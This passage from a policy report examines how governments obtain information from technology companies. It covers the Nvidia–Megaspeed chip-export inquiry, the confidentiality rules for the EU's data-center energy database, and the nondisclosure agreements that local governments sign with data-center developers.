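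The case moved to the Justice Department late in 2025. In the report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), unnamed officials say the move was meant to protect the investigation. Some of them thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and could taint the case. According to the joint statement, the handover came after the June check, which fits this account but suggests a more routine sequence. The Justice Department would have handled any prosecution, so the case might have moved there anyway.

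Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. The Justice Department doesn't comment on continuing investigations. It may have had reason to withhold evidence, since sharing it can expose witnesses or intelligence sources. But Singapore's police, who had helped BIS agents with their check in June, were asking for information that only the United States could provide.

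### Nvidia's own checks

While the governments investigated, Nvidia also looked for Megaspeed's chips. In October 2025, Nvidia said its employees had visited Megaspeed that week and found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November, it told Bloomberg that it had checked the inventory and found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there.

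Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators. Two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Stanciuc. Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed may have moved its equipment, or the operators may have known the customer under its subsidiary's name. If neither is true, Nvidia gave officials a false list. An official could have found the discrepancy by calling the operators.

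Nvidia has also given different explanations for why it stopped selling to Megaspeed. In October 2025, it said that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, and didn't mention a block. In about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had ended the relationship because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. Jensen Huang told senators in December that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors see some boxes. Nvidia may have had several reasons, but only the last would have helped investigators know where to look.

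### The hearings and the two readings

Congress took up the case in November and December 2026. Outlook India (2026) reports that Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials influenced the investigation. After Jensen Huang's House interview on December 1, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Congress must also learn why the administration had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns. The Republican senator Tim Scott ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, Gioino reports.

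At the Senate hearing two days later, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents too. He asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript Hendrix published. Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation into Huang, who now accepts that some of the company's chips reached China.

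Prosecutors had announced no charges in the Megaspeed case as of December 1, 2026. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people with chip smuggling in six other investigations, according to the joint statement.

The case can support the view that the government was in control. Its own monitoring raised the alarm, agents visited two countries, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for its records. Nvidia's decision to block the customer during the investigation also suggests that it wasn't trying to hide the relationship.

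But investigators needed Nvidia's records to trace the sales, and the count they received was badly wrong. Megaspeed also kept importing chips after the block. Officials reportedly never told Nvidia what they suspected, so the company may not have known what to look for, even though it had the best access to the equipment.

The accounts of what Nvidia was told conflict less than they seem to. Officials may have mentioned the unopened boxes informally in 2024 without sending a formal "is informed" letter or revealing that they suspected a Megaspeed executive of spying. By May 2025, Nvidia at least knew that investigators were interested in Megaspeed, because they had named the company when they asked for sales records. Nvidia also says it asked the government whether it had to stop selling to Megaspeed and was told no. If so, officials passed up a chance to stop the sales, perhaps because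 they did not want to alert the suspects.

Officials clearly knew less than they could have, and Nvidia clearly contacted the head of the agency. But Carpenter's test suggests caution about linking the two, because there is no evidence yet of a connection, such as a question that investigators didn't ask or a record they didn't get because of the contact. The records that Scott wants preserved might provide that evidence.

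Journalists uncovered much of what Congress now wants to know. Three days after The New York Times published its first long article on Megaspeed, Senator Tom Cotton cited the investigation in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The reporters could not compel anyone to give them information, but they had customs records and visited addresses in person.

### The European data-center database

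The European Union collects energy information from data centers every year, and industry influence on the rules for its database is easier to document. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those used only for defense or civil protection. That threshold is about half the one in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. Operators report their electricity and water use, their share of renewable energy, the heat they reuse, and some measures of server capacity and data traffic. They don't have to report how many AI chips they have or who uses them.

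The first reports were due in September 2024. Only about a third of the data centers that the European Commission believed had to report did so. Member states had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, so some operators may have faced no penalty for missing the first deadline. The low response rate makes the totals hard to interpret, because operators with efficient sites have more reason to report.

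The directive tells member states to make operators publish most of this information themselves, except for trade secrets and other legally confidential material. It also says that the EU database should be public only in aggregate. In 2024, the Commission adopted a regulation that requires both the Commission and national governments to keep confidential all the information they receive about individual data centers, on the ground that it affects the operators' commercial interests. The regulation therefore treats every figure as secret without the operator having to argue for it, as the directive's exception would require.

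Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, reported in 2026 that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for such a clause when the Commission consulted on a draft. The final wording was almost identical to theirs. This comes much closer to meeting Carpenter's test than anything in the Megaspeed case, because the companies asked for the change in writing and the rule was then changed to match. The Commission may have agreed with their arguments on the merits, but the companies would still have shaped the rule.

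Companies have some good reasons for keeping some information private. Competitors can tell how fast a cloud company is growing from a building's power use over several years, and a public map of large data centers could help someone plan an attack. These reasons are much less convincing for water use, or for the total electricity use of a site that local residents can see.

The rule hides information about individual sites from the public but not from the Commission or national energy ministries, which limits who can correct what governments are told. Suppose an operator reports that a site has 40 megawatts of computing equipment, while satellite images show enough cooling for 100. A researcher could spot the mismatch in an afternoon if the report were public. Instead, only officials with access to the database can find it, and they have thousands of other entries to check. A town council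 considering a second data center from the same operator also can't look up how much water the first one uses, unless the operator or the water utility will say.

### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

In the United States, cities and counties are often the first governments to learn about a planned data center, because the developer needs land, water and permits. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before revealing which company will use the site or how much power and water it will need. They may also give the project a code name and buy the land through a shell company.

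These agreements are common. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers had signed them. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

A project near Tucson, Arizona, shows how nondisclosure agreements can let a government's staff know things the public doesn't. In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County voted to sell 290 acres to the developer of "Project Blue", a large data-center campus. County staff had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the future user's name was not public. In July, the local news site Arizona Luminaria reported, based on a county document, that the user was Amazon Web Services. The developer needed Tucson to annex the site in order to get city water, but the city council unanimously rejected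 the annexation plan in August.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. If landowners learn that Amazon is the buyer, they will ask for more money, and a competitor may try to get the local power supply first. A confidentiality agreement can also help a government, because the developer may share its plans months earlier if officials agree not to repeat them. An official who refuses to sign may learn nothing until the developer files an application, or may lose the project to another county.

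Counties that have each signed a confidentiality agreement can't ask one another whether they are planning for the same data center campus, which makes it harder to remove double counting from forecasts of electricity demand. State officials may not learn of the plans in time either, even though they have to plan for water and power across county lines.

Public-records laws limit how much a nondisclosure agreement can hide. A local government usually can't sign away its duty to release records, and many agreements include a clause acknowledging this. But they often require officials to tell the developer about a request before releasing anything, so that it can object or go to court. The records may not come out until after the vote. Lawmakers in several states have proposed banning these agreements or restricting how long they last.

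A confidentiality agreement that expired before the first public vote would still protect the developer while it was buying land. By the time of the vote, the developer should have an option on the site, a contract that fixes the price, so naming the company would do little to raise its costs. Developers would therefore have a weaker argument for keeping their names secret from the people voting.

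### Are governments the stronger party?

Governments can, however, demand information that companies don't volunteer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require Nvidia to produce export records, and federal prosecutors can use a grand jury to obtain many others. Lying to either is a crime. The Commerce Department could also have put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter.

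Export licenses may be a stronger tool than subpoenas for getting information from a chipmaker, because the company loses money for as long as officials withhold the licenses and so has a good reason to answer questions quickly. In March 2026, after prosecutors charged the three men linked to Super Micro, senators asked the Commerce Department to consider pausing or suspending all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The senators named Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore in their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

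The US government does have the legal power over Nvidia that the reply describes, but officials are unlikely to suspend every license over one company's wrong or late count, because that would hurt honest buyers and friendly governments. A fine for each materially wrong answer would be easier to apply, provided it allowed for honest estimates.

A subpoena is also limited by what investigators know to ask for. BIS could ask Nvidia about Megaspeed because its own monitoring had already found the company, but it could not have asked about a front company it had never heard of. American courts also cannot ordinarily compel data-center operators in Malaysia to cooperate, even when those operators have the best evidence.

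Officials must also be willing to use their powers. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. "Commerce has the pen," he said in November 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker. President Trump said of Lutnick that "he might have delayed it". If Bessent is right, the Commerce Department had enough information to act and chose to wait. Better reporting by Nvidia would not have solved that problem, but it could have made the delay harder to defend if Congress had seen the same figures at the time.

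Other governments are weaker than Washington in different ways. Singapore could detain and question people on its own territory but needed American help to learn what American companies knew. A county cannot investigate Amazon's business, but it can refuse to sell land until the company answers its questions. Tucson used this kind of power against one of the world's largest companies when it refused to annex the site.

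In all these cases, officials have the most power before they approve something. Developers that still need a vote and chipmakers that still need a license have to answer questions. Once the building is open or the chips have shipped, officials have to find out what happened, often from a company that has already been paid. If the November 2026 rule had been in force when Megaspeed bought its first $2 billion of chips, BIS could have asked, before allowing the next shipment, who owned Megaspeed and why its equipment was still in boxes.
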